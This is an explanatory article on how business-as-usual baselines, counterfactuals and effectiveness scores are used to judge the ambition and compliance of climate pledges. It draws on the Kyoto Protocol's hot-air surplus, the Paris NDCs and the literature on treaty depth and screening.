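# Business-as-usual baselines for measuring the ambition of emissions pledges

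## Why a pledge needs a baseline

An emissions pledge is a government's public commitment to hold its country's greenhouse gas emissions to some level by some date. The wording of a pledge rarely shows how much it demands, because emissions might have reached the promised level anyway through a recession, cheap gas displacing coal, or a law passed years earlier. Analysts therefore compare the pledge with an estimate of the counterfactual, which is what emissions would be without the pledge. The most common estimate is a business-as-usual (BAU) baseline, a projection that assumes no new effort. Because nobody can observe the counterfactual, a baseline is a guess, and two competent analysts can guess very differently.

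### The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement

Most of the pledges that analysts have studied come from two agreements under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty. The earlier agreement, the *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UNFCCC, 1997), set numerical limits for industrialised countries only. Each had to keep its emissions of six greenhouse gases from 2008 to 2012 within an "assigned amount". This was the country's emissions in a base year, usually 1990, multiplied by a percentage listed for it in the Protocol and then by five, the number of years in the period. A country with a listed 92 per cent and 1990 emissions of 100 million tonnes could thus emit 460 million tonnes over the period. The percentages ranged from 92, for the European Community and many others, to 110 for Iceland, and the collective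 aim was a cut of at least 5 per cent below 1990. Countries could trade parts of their assigned amounts and carry unused parts forward. Russia had a large surplus, known as "hot air", because its emissions had fallen steeply since 1990 for reasons unrelated to climate policy.

The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* (2015) sets a shared goal of holding warming "well below 2 °C" above pre-industrial levels while pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. Each Party (each country that has joined) writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution or NDC, and must submit a new one every five years. Each new NDC must go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", but the Agreement gives no formula for working out what that is. A Party must pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving its NDC, though it is not obliged to achieve it. By 18 November 2026, 167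 Parties had communicated their new NDCs, according to the UNFCCC's *DRAFT TEXT* (2026) for the main decision of that month's climate talks.

### Turning a target into tonnes

The Paris Agreement lets governments choose how to state their targets, and they have chosen several incompatible forms. Comparing the targets requires converting them all to tonnes of emissions. The climate-impacts encyclopedia ISIpedia, which covers the NDCs submitted by the end of 2020, explains what the conversion involves.

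A target set as an absolute level, such as 500 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2030, needs no conversion because it is already in tonnes. ("CO2 equivalent" counts methane and the other greenhouse gases by how much they warm the planet relative to carbon dioxide.) Only eight countries used this as their main form of target, though more than 90 others also gave the absolute figure or the numbers needed to calculate it.

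A cut from a past year, such as 30 per cent below 1990, requires an estimate of that year's emissions, and national inventories supply fairly good ones. But the choice of year affects how ambitious a pledge looks. In *Normalisation of Paris agreement NDCs to enhance transparency and ambition* (2019), the environmental economists King and van den Bergh restated every first-round NDC as a change from 2015 emissions. Russia had pledged 25 per cent below 1990 and Australia 26 to 28 per cent below 2005, which sound similar. Measured from 2015, Australia's emissions would fall by about 9 per cent and Russia's would rise by 13 per cent, because Russia emitted much more in 1990 than in 2015.

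A baseline target, which promises a cut below BAU, requires a forecast of population and economic growth, and of the energy use, transport and farming that will accompany it. The UNFCCC's *Nationally determined contributions under the Paris Agreement* (2024), which surveys 168 NDCs, lists the factors that governments reported, such as vehicle numbers, livestock trends, urbanisation, and energy use and waste per tourist. Some NDCs give the resulting baseline in tonnes, but for those that don't, the analyst has to supply one.

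Baselines differ widely, so similar percentage cuts can lead to very different emissions. Mexico pledged 22 per cent below BAU in its first NDC, and Pakistan offered 20 per cent if it received outside support. Mexico's baseline for 2030 was 38 per cent above its 2015 emissions, while Pakistan's was 241 per cent above. King and van den Bergh calculate that Pakistan's emissions would rise by 182 per cent under its pledge and Mexico's would fall by 11 per cent. The Mexican figure can't come from the 22 per cent pledge, which on that baseline allows a rise of about 8 per cent, still far less than Pakistan's. It fits the larger cut that Mexico offered on conditions.

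An intensity target is a cut in emissions per unit of gross domestic product (GDP), and here the analyst has to forecast the economy:

target emissions = base-year emissions × (1 − promised cut) × (target-year GDP ÷ base-year GDP)

If a country pledges to cut its emissions per unit of GDP by 35 per cent, its total emissions can rise by 30 per cent if the economy doubles, but must fall slightly if it grows by half. China and India both chose this kind of target for their first NDCs. Because they are among the three largest emitters, uncertainty about their economic growth makes any estimate of future world emissions more uncertain.

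The four forms are not the only difficulty. Some NDCs list projects, such as new solar farms, and contain no emissions target. Others leave out some gases. China's first target covered only carbon dioxide, and King and van den Bergh calculate that this left 2.5 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent, 4.9 per cent of the world's emissions, outside the commitment. Many pledges have two parts, one unconditional and one that depends on foreign finance or technology. A few pledges are unclear. The Bahamas promised 30 per cent below BAU on one page of its 2016 NDC and 30 per cent below 2010 levels on another. The two targets agree only if the country expected no growth in emissions over the twenty years from 2010. ISIpedia used the BAU version.

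### Five yardsticks

Once the target is in tonnes, analysts need a reference point to compare it with. They use five, and much disagreement about whether a pledge is "ambitious" comes from people using different reference points without saying so.

Past emissions are the most certain of the five because they have already happened, but they are a poor guide to effort. When King and van den Bergh measured all pledges against 2015 emissions, countries with cuts from a historical year came out 16 per cent lower by 2030 on average, and countries with intensity targets came out 61 per cent higher. Part of that gap arises because different kinds of countries choose different forms of target. A poor country with a fast-growing economy may work hard to hold its emissions to a 30 per cent rise, while a rich country with a shrinking steel industry may see a 10 per cent fall without any effort. King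 and van den Bergh acknowledge that judging effort or fairness would take more informative measures than theirs.

A government's own business-as-usual baseline allows for growth, and the government knows its economy better than most outsiders do. But it has an obvious reason to set the baseline high, since every tonne it adds makes the same target look like a bigger cut. Baseline targets remain common in the current round of pledges. The International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026) finds that most emerging and developing economies have pledged cuts against a baseline of faster growth, and that their energy emissions would still increase on net over the next decade. Nigeria, however, has replaced its baseline target with a cut of 32.2 per cent from 2018 levels by 2035.

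An independent BAU comes from someone with no stake in the pledge. ISIpedia takes its baseline from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, a set of storylines about population and economic growth that climate modellers share. It uses the "middle-of-the-road" storyline, in which social and economic patterns shift little from those of the past. This removes the government's incentive to exaggerate, though choosing a storyline still requires judgment. The baseline may also miss a country's particular circumstances, because the modellers scale regional results down to countries.

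The choice of baseline scenario can matter a good deal. In November 2025 Simon Stiell, the head of the UNFCCC secretariat, wrote to governments that their pledges would put world emissions in 2035 about 12 per cent below 2019, compared with a rise of 20 to 48 per cent projected before the Paris Agreement. According to a footnote, the pre-Paris range comes from the upper three scenarios, which assume little or no climate policy. A lower scenario would have made the improvement look smaller.

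A current-policy projection includes only the policies that governments have adopted by a stated date, so a carbon tax passed in June would appear in a July projection but not a May one. Meeting a target below this projection requires further policies, unless conditions turn out more favourable than the modellers assumed, while existing policies are enough to meet a target above it. The Climate Action Tracker, a group that rates governments' pledges, uses the policy projection in place of any target above it when estimating future warming in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

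Unlike the other four, a benchmark pathway starts from a climate goal and works back to the emissions that the goal permits. It therefore describes what is needed, whether or not anyone expects it to happen. The best-known benchmarks appear in the annual Emissions Gap Report of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). According to the summary of the 2026 edition, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), world emissions have to fall 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035 to bring warming back to 1.5 °C by the end of the century after a temporary overshoot.

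Benchmarks change too. UNEP's 2025 edition used a pathway with little or no overshoot that assumed deep cuts from 2020 onwards. Those cuts did not happen, and UNEP now considers that pathway out of reach. If governments carried out every NDC in full, including the conditional parts, emissions in 2035 would exceed the new pathway by 16 billion tonnes, compared with 25 billion for the old one. The nine-billion-tonne difference comes from the change of pathway, not from stronger pledges. Applying a global pathway to a single country also requires a view about that country's fair share of the effort, and governments have never agreed on a rule for that.

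### An invented example

A hypothetical country emits 100 million tonnes (Mt) a year today, and its government pledges to be 25 per cent below business as usual (BAU) in 2035. The government's own BAU projection for that year is 160 Mt, so the target is 120 Mt. Independent modellers expect BAU emissions of 130 Mt. Policies already in force lead to 120 Mt. A benchmark pathway that includes a fair-share rule gives the country 70 Mt.

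| Yardstick | Level | The 120 Mt target compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Government's own BAU for 2035 | 160 Mt | 25% cut |
| Independent BAU for 2035 | 130 Mt | 8% cut |
| Current-policy projection for 2035 | 120 Mt | no change |
| Emissions today | 100 Mt | 20% rise |
| Benchmark pathway for 2035 | 70 Mt | 50 Mt too high |

Every row is arithmetically correct, so a minister can announce a 25 per cent cut and an opponent can denounce a 20 per cent rise without either of them lying.

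The government claims a reduction of 40 Mt (160 minus 120), but 30 Mt of that is the difference between its baseline and the modellers'. If the modellers are right, the country would never have emitted those 30 Mt, so it cannot cut them. Existing policies already deliver the remaining 10 Mt.

Whether the pledge achieves anything depends on why the government passed the policies. If it passed them last year to meet the pledge, the pledge reduces emissions by 10 Mt, but this doesn't show up against the current-policy projection because the projection already includes the reduction. If the government passed them to clean up city air and would have done so anyway, the pledge achieves nothing. The five numbers are not enough to determine which case applies.

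### Deep, kept, enough

Three questions about a pledge tend to run together in public argument.

Whether a pledge is deep depends on how far it requires the country to depart from what it would otherwise have done. This question is the hardest because it needs a counterfactual. Stiell's before-and-after comparison is some evidence for the world as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement the pledges caused. UNEP finds that solar and wind power have outgrown even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015. Some of that growth is due to climate policy, and some would surely have come from falling prices alone.

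A country complies with its pledge if its emissions come in at or below the promised number. Checking an absolute target requires an emissions inventory but no baseline. (Under Kyoto, a country could also comply by buying allowances from another.) With a baseline target, a government that revises its BAU changes the number it has to meet. The UNFCCC's 2024 survey found that 84 per cent of Parties with new or updated NDCs had changed the basis of their targets, including reference points and BAU scenarios, and that for some of them expected emissions shifted significantly for reasons other than a change in the target itself. Early evidence on compliance is mildly encouraging. According to the UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports*, fifty Parties, with 58.6 per cent of world emissions, have made initial progress towards their 2030 targets. A country can also leave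 the Paris Agreement before its compliance can be assessed, as the United States did when its withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

Judging whether a pledge is adequate requires a benchmark. UNEP's pathway requires a 45 per cent cut in emissions by 2035, but full implementation of the new NDCs would deliver 11 to 15 per cent, so the world's pledges are not enough.

Any combination of answers is possible. If the invented country emits 118 Mt in 2035, it has kept its pledge and cut 12 Mt relative to the independent baseline, but it is 48 Mt above its benchmark. If it had instead pledged 75 Mt and emitted 85 Mt, it would have broken its pledge and missed the benchmark, but it would have cut 45 Mt relative to the same baseline.

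## Why high compliance does not show a deep commitment

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign. By the early 1990s, a group of lawyers and political scientists, whom their critics called the managerial school, had concluded from this that international agreements need little enforcement. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that compliance was high but rejected this conclusion. They pointed out that states choose which treaties to write, and a state that promises only what it was going to do anyway will keep its promise without any threat of punishment.

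They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting the music budget does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The players make about the same small number of mistakes in both, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But she didn't check whether the orchestras with less rehearsal time had switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

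### Depth

The equivalent of a piece's difficulty for a treaty is its depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Ideally they would have measured how much of the possible gain from perfect cooperation a treaty captures, but the perfect treaty is hard to identify. What a treaty requires may also differ from what it achieves.

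Where no trustworthy estimate of the counterfactual exists, they would use either conditions at the time of signing or the trend before it. They admit that both are crude, and the two can give very different results. If a country's emissions have been growing by 2 per cent a year, a ten-year freeze has no depth when measured against emissions at signing, but is an 18 per cent cut when measured against the trend.

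By this measure, some celebrated agreements look shallow. The second Strategic Arms Limitation treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent. The Montreal Protocol required large cuts in chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler concluded that polluters were ready to make those cuts voluntarily. Downs and colleagues add that most of the cuts came before ratification. But governments and firms may cut early because they expect a treaty, so this timing is weaker evidence than it seems.

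The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War fit the argument less well. One eliminated a class of missiles from Europe and another cut strategic warheads by 40 per cent, with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept that these may be real exceptions, but they also question the counterfactual, because the earlier trend in weapons production came from a Soviet system that had ceased to exist. Their objection is fair, but a critic can easily make a deep treaty look shallow by revising the counterfactual afterwards.

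### Why deeper agreements are harder to keep

An invented example shows the link between depth and enforcement. Two countries emit greenhouse gases, and each million tonnes (Mt) that either country cuts saves each of them $40 million a year in damage. The first million tonnes costs a country $10 million a year to cut, the second $30 million, the third $50 million, the fourth $70 million and the fifth $90 million.

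Without an agreement, each country cuts 2 Mt, because cutting a third megatonne would cost it $50 million and bring it only $40 million in benefits. But the third megatonne is worth $80 million to the two countries together, as is the fourth, and they do best together if each cuts 4 Mt. In the table, a country that cheats goes back to cutting 2 Mt while the other keeps to the treaty.

| Cut required of each country | Depth | Yearly net gain if both comply | Yearly net gain from cheating | Temptation to cheat |
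|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Mt | 0 | $120m | $120m | $0 |
| 3 Mt | 1 Mt | $150m | $160m | $10m |
| 4 Mt | 2 Mt | $160m | $200m | $40m |

A treaty that required no cuts below business-as-usual emissions would have a perfect compliance record without any enforcement, but it would change nothing. Doubling the required cut from 1 Mt to 2 Mt below that baseline quadruples the temptation to break the treaty.

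Suppose the only available punishment is for the other country to drop back to 2 Mt as well. Under the 3 Mt treaty, a country that cheats gains $10 million in the first year and then loses $30 million for each year of punishment, so the threat of one year is more than enough to deter it. Under the 4 Mt treaty, it gains $40 million and then loses $40 million a year. If it values next year's money even slightly less than this year's, one year of punishment will not deter it, and the threatened punishment has to last two years.

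Downs and colleagues get the same pattern from a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if each side knows that cheating will bring two periods of punishment. With permanent punishment, the deepest cut that holds is 37.19 per cent. The precise figure depends on the payoffs and interest rate they chose, but the limit arises because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts get deeper.

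The history of trade agreements is at least consistent with this. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), either party to a dispute could veto the ruling, and sanctions were used only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also set up the World Trade Organization, which authorises retaliation unless its members unanimously object.

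### The managerial reply

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states seldom break a treaty because they have calculated that it benefits them. States usually fall short because the wording is ambiguous, because they lack the capacity to do what they promised, or because social or economic conditions have changed in ways they could not control. Threats do little to fix such failures, because punishing a government that has no working emissions inventory will not give it one. The managerial remedies are better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. Chayes and Chayes also think it is a mistake to demand strict compliance as long as overall compliance is acceptable for the treaty's purpose.

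Some violations don't fit this account. Few governments claimed that the European Community subsidised wheat flour and pasta because it had misunderstood the GATT. Other cases are harder to classify. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the limit or more. A new convention then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. These were expensive and took up cargo space, yet nearly every owner installed them. The managerial school counts this as a success for transparency. Downs and colleagues reply that a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both are probably right, since a port can threaten detention far more easily over a missing tank than over a slick in mid-ocean.

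The best managerial reply is that the temptation to defect can change, though the payoff table treats it as fixed. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined. If a new technology halves the cost of every cut in the example, each country will cut 4 Mt on its own, and the deepest treaty in the table will need no enforcement.

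A treaty is no longer deep if costs have fallen so far that both countries would now make the cuts anyway. The exception is a treaty that itself caused the fall in costs, say by creating a market for the new technology. The counterfactual should then still use the old costs, and the treaty is deep even though no threats were needed to enforce it. Downs and colleagues don't deny that this can happen, but they object that policymakers know little about how to bring it about and rather more about how to enforce an agreement.

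### Treaties that select the willing

A treaty can also have a good compliance record because only states that already meet its terms join it. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. The patients who take it already differed from those who don't, so a later difference in their health is weak evidence of the drug's effect.

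Her case is Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which a country promises not to restrict payments abroad for ordinary transactions such as imports. An earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons found signatories up to 27 per cent less likely to impose restrictions than comparable non-signatories. Von Stein used the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, to examine what countries did before they signed. The share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the last four years before signature. After allowing for economic conditions, she could not distinguish their behaviour in those years from that of countries that had already signed.

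She then built a statistical model in which unmeasured qualities, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, could influence both whether a country signed and whether it restricted payments. Selection accounted for 31 to 95 per cent of the treaty effect found with the standard method. The remaining estimated effect was a 13 per cent lower chance of restrictions in the first year after a country had lifted them, and almost nothing from the second year on.

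The early improvement may instead reflect governments lifting restrictions because they were about to sign and wanted a good reputation afterwards. Von Stein thinks this unlikely, partly because countries were more prone to restrict payments in later years than in the year they signed, which would have hurt the reputation they were trying to protect. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, dispute both her statistical method, which they say rests on strong assumptions, and her conclusion. They argue that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members, so evidence of screening does not rule out constraint. This seems right, and von Stein's own first-year result is an example. The remaining disagreement is over how large the constraint is.

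Under the Paris Agreement, selection happens mainly when governments set their targets rather than when they join, since nearly every country joined. Each government writes its own target, and one that has just passed a climate law can set its target at the level the law will deliver. Under the Kyoto Protocol, governments chose whether to ratify, so researchers who estimate its effect statistically have to account for selection at that stage.

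### Scoring what a treaty achieved

Depth describes what a treaty asks for. Helm and Sprinz (2000), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, score what it achieved, as a share of what it could have achieved. (A regime is a treaty together with the rules and institutions around it.)

effectiveness = (actual result − no-regime result) ÷ (collective optimum − no-regime result)

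The no-regime result is the counterfactual, and the collective optimum is what the countries would do if they acted as one. The score runs from 0, if the regime changed nothing, to 1, if it achieved everything cooperation could. In the two-country example, the no-regime cut is 2 Mt and the optimum is 4 Mt, so a treaty requiring a 3 Mt cut scores 0.5 if both countries comply.

Helm and Sprinz applied the formula to acid rain in Europe. A 1985 protocol required its parties to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent between 1980 and 1993, and emissions across the region fell by 49 per cent. To estimate the no-regime result, research teams in ten countries interviewed experts from government, environmental groups and universities about how far their country would have cut emissions on its own. A specialist who had long followed the regime answered the same question for every country, and Helm and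 Sprinz averaged the answers where they differed. They estimated that emissions across the region would have fallen by 41 per cent without the regime.

They derived the optimum from the same interviews. A government acting alone should keep cutting until the next tonne costs more than it is worth to that government, so the point at which it would have stopped reveals how much it values cleaner air. With those values, and data on how far pollution drifts across borders, they calculated the cuts that would minimise total costs for all the countries together. These came to 62 per cent. The score is therefore

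(49 − 41) ÷ (62 − 41) = 8 ÷ 21 = 0.38

or 0.39 in their own table, presumably because they rounded only at the end.

Judged by compliance alone, the regime would look like a triumph, because emissions fell 19 points further than the protocol required. If the experts were right, though, the region would have beaten the 30 per cent target by 11 points with no regime at all. For the region as a whole, the target had no depth in Downs's sense, yet the regime seems to have produced 8 points of extra reductions. It may have done this by means other than the target. Helm and Sprinz cite research by Thomas Gehring, who found that the regime generated domestic political pressure even in countries that had refused to sign the protocol, including Britain.

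Everything depends on the 41, which is an average of opinions about something that never happened. Here is the same calculation with other values, holding the optimum at 62:

| Cut without the regime | Regime's contribution | Possible contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 14 points | 27 points | 0.52 |
| 41% (experts' estimate) | 8 points | 21 points | 0.38 |
| 45% | 4 points | 17 points | 0.24 |
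| 49% | 0 points | 13 points | 0 |

Moving the counterfactual from 35 to 45 per cent more than halves the score, and informed people could easily differ by ten points about what two dozen governments would have done over thirteen years that included the collapse of communism. In the full method the optimum would move as well, because Helm and Sprinz calculate it from the no-regime figure. The optimum is also uncertain for a separate reason, which is that their main estimate assumes damage accelerates as pollution builds up. If damage rises in a straight line instead, the optimum becomes 76 per cent and the score drops to 0.24. For nitrogen oxides, where the estimates were 11, 14 and 21 per cent, the counterfactual rests on one expert's judgment.

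### The dispute over the score

Oran Young, a founder of research on international regimes, criticised the method in *Inferences and Indices* (2001). Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal replied in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (2003), conceding some points and contesting others.

Helm and Sprinz treat the no-regime result as a Nash equilibrium, in which no country can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, like the 2 Mt cuts in the example. Young objected that some situations have several such equilibria, and his critics agree. He also called the equilibrium a worst case that leaves no room for informal cooperation and so overstates the regime's effect. Hovi and colleagues reply that some equilibria do involve cooperation, and that the interviewed experts knew how much countries were already cooperating before the regime began. The second reply is stronger because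 the published scores are based on the interviews. This reliance on interviews also means that game theory contributes less to the counterfactual than one would expect from the formal model.

Young's broader complaint was that a model of governments bargaining leaves out population, economic growth and technology, which all shape emissions. Hovi and colleagues accept this but say the same is true of every theory in political science, and they quote the philosopher Jon Elster: "you can't beat something with nothing". Young had suggested an alternative, which was to start from conditions before the regime and trace how much of the later change the regime plausibly caused. Hovi and colleagues consider the starting level a poor baseline by itself, because it omits whatever would have changed in the meantime. The quality of the answer then depends on how carefully the researcher traces the regime's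 effect.

The two sides are closer on the collective optimum. Young called it "an essentially contested concept" and worried that a regime could score well even if its harmful side effects outweighed its benefits. Hovi and colleagues agree that analysts can define the optimum by economic gain, ecological thresholds or political feasibility, among other ways, and say that the formula works with any of them. The formula therefore remains usable, but analysts who pick different optima will still give the same treaty different scores.

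Neither side persuaded the other. Young (2003), in *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, argued that the revised version did not solve the basic problems with either the no-regime result or the optimum. In a last rejoinder, *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution* (2003), Hovi and colleagues called the method imperfect but not fundamentally flawed. They added that most rival methods estimate only whether a regime made a difference, not whether it solved the problem. Young and Underdal later joined Helmut Breitmeier to compare the results of two large research projects, and in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* they agreed that regimes do make a difference.

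The most useful part of the defence is Hovi and colleagues' argument that even a biased counterfactual can show whether a regime has become more or less effective, provided the bias is about the same before and after. This works when an analyst uses the same method to compare one regime at two dates. But with a single pledge there is no second estimate to cancel the error, and a counterfactual that is off by ten points can make a demanding target seem to require no effort.

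## Surplus allowances under the Kyoto Protocol

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a target that required no cuts could lead to higher emissions than having no target, because countries could sell their surplus allowances to others. Each allowance, called an assigned amount unit (AAU), permitted the emission of one tonne of CO2 equivalent between 2008 and 2012. A government whose target was above its business-as-usual emissions had spare AAUs to sell without making any effort to reduce emissions. Russia and Ukraine held most of this surplus, known as "hot air".

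### How the surplus arose

Russia and Ukraine promised to keep their average emissions at the 1990 level. In that year Russia emitted 3.32 billion tonnes and Ukraine 0.92 billion, according to *The Phantom Menace* (2012), a briefing by Carbon Market Watch, which campaigns on carbon trading. Over five years, that gave Russia 16.6 billion AAUs and Ukraine 4.6 billion.

But the Soviet economy collapsed soon after 1990. Factories closed across the region, and emissions fell by as much as 40 per cent in Russia and 60 per cent in Ukraine (den Elzen, Roelfsema and Slingerland, *Too hot to handle*, 2009). Neither country's emissions had returned close to their 1990 level when the target period began.

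| Billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 1990 | 3.32 | 0.92 |
| Allowances for 2008–2012 | 16.6 | 4.6 |
| Average of 2008 and 2009 emissions | 2.19 | 0.40 |
| Five years at that average | 10.9 | 2.0 |
| Surplus | 5.7 | 2.6 |

The two countries' combined surplus of 8.3 billion tonnes is nearly 40 per cent of the allowances they received. The figure is approximate because it assumes that the last three years resembled the first two.

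Most of the fall in emissions had already happened by 1997, when negotiators settled the targets, and they could have used a later base year or a lower percentage of base-year emissions. Morel and Shishlov (2014) write in *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* that the negotiators knew about the surplus and expected large sales to the United States.

Four other countries, Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania, improved their position by choosing base years before 1990, as a decision of the climate talks allowed. Their emissions in those years were 15 to 17 per cent higher than in 1990. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and 116 million in its chosen year could promise a 6 per cent cut and still emit 109 million tonnes, 9 per cent more than in 1990. *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations* (Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor, 2001) calculates that these choices turned Eastern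 Europe's combined target from a 7 per cent cut below 1990 into a 3.3 per cent rise. Climate Action Network's campaign newsletter *Will Doha Burst the Hot Air bubble?* (2012) pointed out that Poland promised to cut emissions to 6 per cent below their 1988 level, although in 1997 they were already about 20 per cent below it.

Richer countries could also gain from the base year. The Protocol let a country add land-use emissions to its base if land use had been a net source of emissions in 1990. Morel and Shishlov find that this raised Australia's base-year figure by 31.6 per cent. Any later fall in land clearing counted towards Australia's target, whatever the reason for it.

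### Six forecasts of the surplus

The size of the Russian and Ukrainian surplus depended on how quickly the two economies recovered. Victor and colleagues estimated it from six scenarios of the world's energy system, which more than 100 regional experts had reviewed. They counted only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and measured it in tonnes of carbon. One tonne of carbon corresponds to about 3.67 tonnes of CO2.

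| Scenario | Million tonnes of carbon, 2008–2012 | Billion tonnes of CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| High growth, mostly coal | 12 | 0.04 |
| High growth, mostly oil and gas | 130 | 0.5 |
| High growth, renewables and nuclear | 468 | 1.7 |
| Green policies, nuclear phased out later | 677 | 2.5 |
| Green policies, new nuclear | 703 | 2.6 |
| Middle course | 1,117 | 4.1 |

The highest estimate of the surplus is more than ninety times the lowest. Neither of the scenarios behind these estimates includes any new climate policy, so the gap comes from their different assumptions about growth and fuel. In the coal scenario, which gives the lowest estimate, the former Soviet economies recover fast and use up almost the whole surplus, while in the middle course, which gives the highest, they stay weak. The two green scenarios include a carbon tax but still produce a smaller surplus than the middle course, because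 their former Soviet economy is about 11 per cent larger in 2020. The tax starts low, and over so short a period it reduces emissions by less than the extra growth adds.

Even the middle course was too low. It put the surplus at 4.1 billion tonnes of CO2, half the 8.3 billion that arose, though the two figures are not quite comparable because the larger one includes other greenhouse gases. Fossil CO2 made up 79 per cent of Russia's emissions in 1990. If it made up the same share of the surplus, the comparable figure is about 6.5 billion tonnes, and the highest of the six forecasts was still more than a third below that.

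Victor and colleagues had warned that forecasters kept underestimating the depth of the recession. They also reported that the US Energy Information Administration had recently raised its estimate of the surplus, partly because the recession had lasted longer than its analysts expected and partly because the recovering economies were burning more gas and less coal. Expert reviewers thought the middle course scenario was the most likely, so their judgment was better than the spread suggests, although they were too optimistic about the economy.

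A negotiator who wanted to set Russia's target exactly at business as usual would have had little basis for doing so. The six scenarios projected Russian emissions between 0.3 and 27 per cent below the 1990 level, but actual emissions in 2008 and 2009 were about 34 per cent below it. A range of scenarios shows how much the projections depend on their assumptions, but actual emissions can still fall outside that range.

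### The compliance record

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) examines the final accounts of the 36 countries that took full part in the first commitment period. Nine of them, including Japan, Spain and Norway, emitted more than their targets allowed. Their combined excess was only about 1 per cent of the emissions that the Protocol capped, and they covered it with allowances and credits from elsewhere, so all 36 countries complied.

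The 36 countries together emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their combined target. Shishlov and colleagues put hot air at 2.2 billion tonnes a year, so the group would have beaten its target by 0.2 billion without it. Generous rules for counting forests and other land accounted for another 0.4 billion. On these figures, the group would have missed its target by about 0.2 billion tonnes a year without both the hot air and the land rules. The Clean Development Mechanism, which credited countries for funding cuts in the developing world, supplied 0.3 billion tonnes of credits a year and could have filled the gap.

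The finding depends on how they count hot air, using a method Morel and Shishlov had set out two years earlier. The method subtracts the formerly communist countries' emissions in 1997, when governments adopted the Protocol, from those countries' base-year emissions. The difference is 2.22 billion tonnes a year. Without it, the group's combined target would have been a cut of 22.5 per cent instead of 4 per cent.

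This method uses conditions at the time of signing as its baseline, one of the crude substitutes for a counterfactual that Downs and colleagues were prepared to accept. It assumes that without climate policy these countries would have kept emitting at the 1997 level for the next fifteen years. It overstates the hot air if their economies would have pushed emissions back up, and understates it if old industries would have kept closing. Raising the estimate of hot air by a tenth would eliminate the margin of 0.2 billion tonnes.

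Complying without hot air is also less impressive than it sounds, partly because the United States never ratified the Protocol and Canada withdrew. Shishlov and colleagues calculate that the two countries' participation would have reduced the group's margin by about 1 billion tonnes a year. When both countries are included and hot air is excluded, Morel and Shishlov find a shortfall of around 1.2 billion tonnes a year, before counting forests. The financial crisis, which nobody had planned for in 1997, also helped, as annual emissions in developed countries fell by 1.5 billion tonnes between 2007 and 2009.

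The research network Climate Strategies, however, notes that emissions in the European Union and Japan were at least 20 per cent below the central projections made after 1997. Some of that gap may be due to policy and some to forecasting error of the kind that Victor and colleagues encountered. The statistical studies address whether the Protocol itself lowered emissions.

Canada's withdrawal shows how cheap compliance had become. Its government said that staying in would cost $14 billion. Canada was 728 million units short, and by early 2014 credits were selling for around ten cents each, so Morel and Shishlov estimated a minimum cost of $70 million to $80 million. They expected that Canadian buying would have raised the price only to a limited extent, because the market had so many spare units.

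### Selling the surplus

Victor and colleagues had valued the surplus in their middle scenario at between $22 billion and $170 billion. Eastern European countries earned far less without American buyers. Morel and Shishlov estimate that these countries exported about 800 million AAUs and 630 million project credits, for perhaps a few billion euros. Even much of this total was not hot air, because most of the AAUs moved automatically when companies traded permits inside the European Union's carbon market.

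Some governments tried to make direct sales of surplus allowances more acceptable through Green Investment Schemes, in which the seller promised to spend the money on cutting emissions at home. Japan, which was short of allowances, bought from Ukraine, the Czech Republic and Estonia on these terms.

Countries could also sell surplus AAUs through Joint Implementation (JI). An investor paid for a project, such as repairing a leaking gas pipeline, in another country with a Kyoto target and received an emission reduction unit (ERU) for each tonne saved. The host country made each ERU by converting one of its own AAUs.

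In a country with a tight target, converting AAUs into ERUs worked as a safeguard. If a project cut no emissions, the host had given away an allowance it needed and had to make the cut elsewhere. But a country with billions of spare AAUs lost nothing by approving such a project. It also gained a unit that was easier to sell, because European companies could use ERUs to meet their obligations, while AAUs were traded mostly by governments.

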